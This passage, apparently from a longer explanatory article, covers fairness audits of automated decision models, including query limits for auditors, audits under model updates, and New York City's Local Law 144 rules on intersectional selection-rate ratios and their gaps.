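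Ajarra and Basu also prove limits on the number of queries, and these limits need no assumption about P and NP. If the possible models include many that each differ from a fair model on a single query, the auditor has to ask a large number of those queries to learn the pattern. Estimating only the overall gap is easier, and the number of queries it takes does not depend on the model's complexity.

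Owners may also change a model after an audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes that the auditor identify replacement models that preserve the audited property. If that property is statistical parity, a lottery and the balanced XOR rule are interchangeable, because both have an overall gap of zero. To prevent an owner from replacing the lottery with the XOR rule, the audit would also have to cover the subgroups.

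### New York City's combined categories

New York City is one of the few places where the law requires an audit of combined categories. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary. The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which began enforcing the law in July 2023, require the auditor to compute a selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combinations. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

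The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate among the categories compared. For the firm that hired no black women, the ratios are 0.38 for white men, 1 for black men, 0.63 for white women and 0 for black women. The separate ratios for sex and race are all 1, so only the combined calculation reveals the exclusion. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0, though other discrimination laws still apply.

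Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but they must explain the omission and report the category's size and selection rate. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, such a category could contain almost 1,000 people, enough to measure a large gap well. For people whose sex or race is unknown, auditors report only a count.

The rules do not require combinations with age, disability, religion or parenthood, so an audit could miss both the three-way rule based on sex, race and age and the policy in *Phillips*. The rules also do not require a separate comparison for each level of qualification. The data may come from several employers that use the same tool, so a tool that favours men at one company and women at another could show equal rates for men and women in the published summary.
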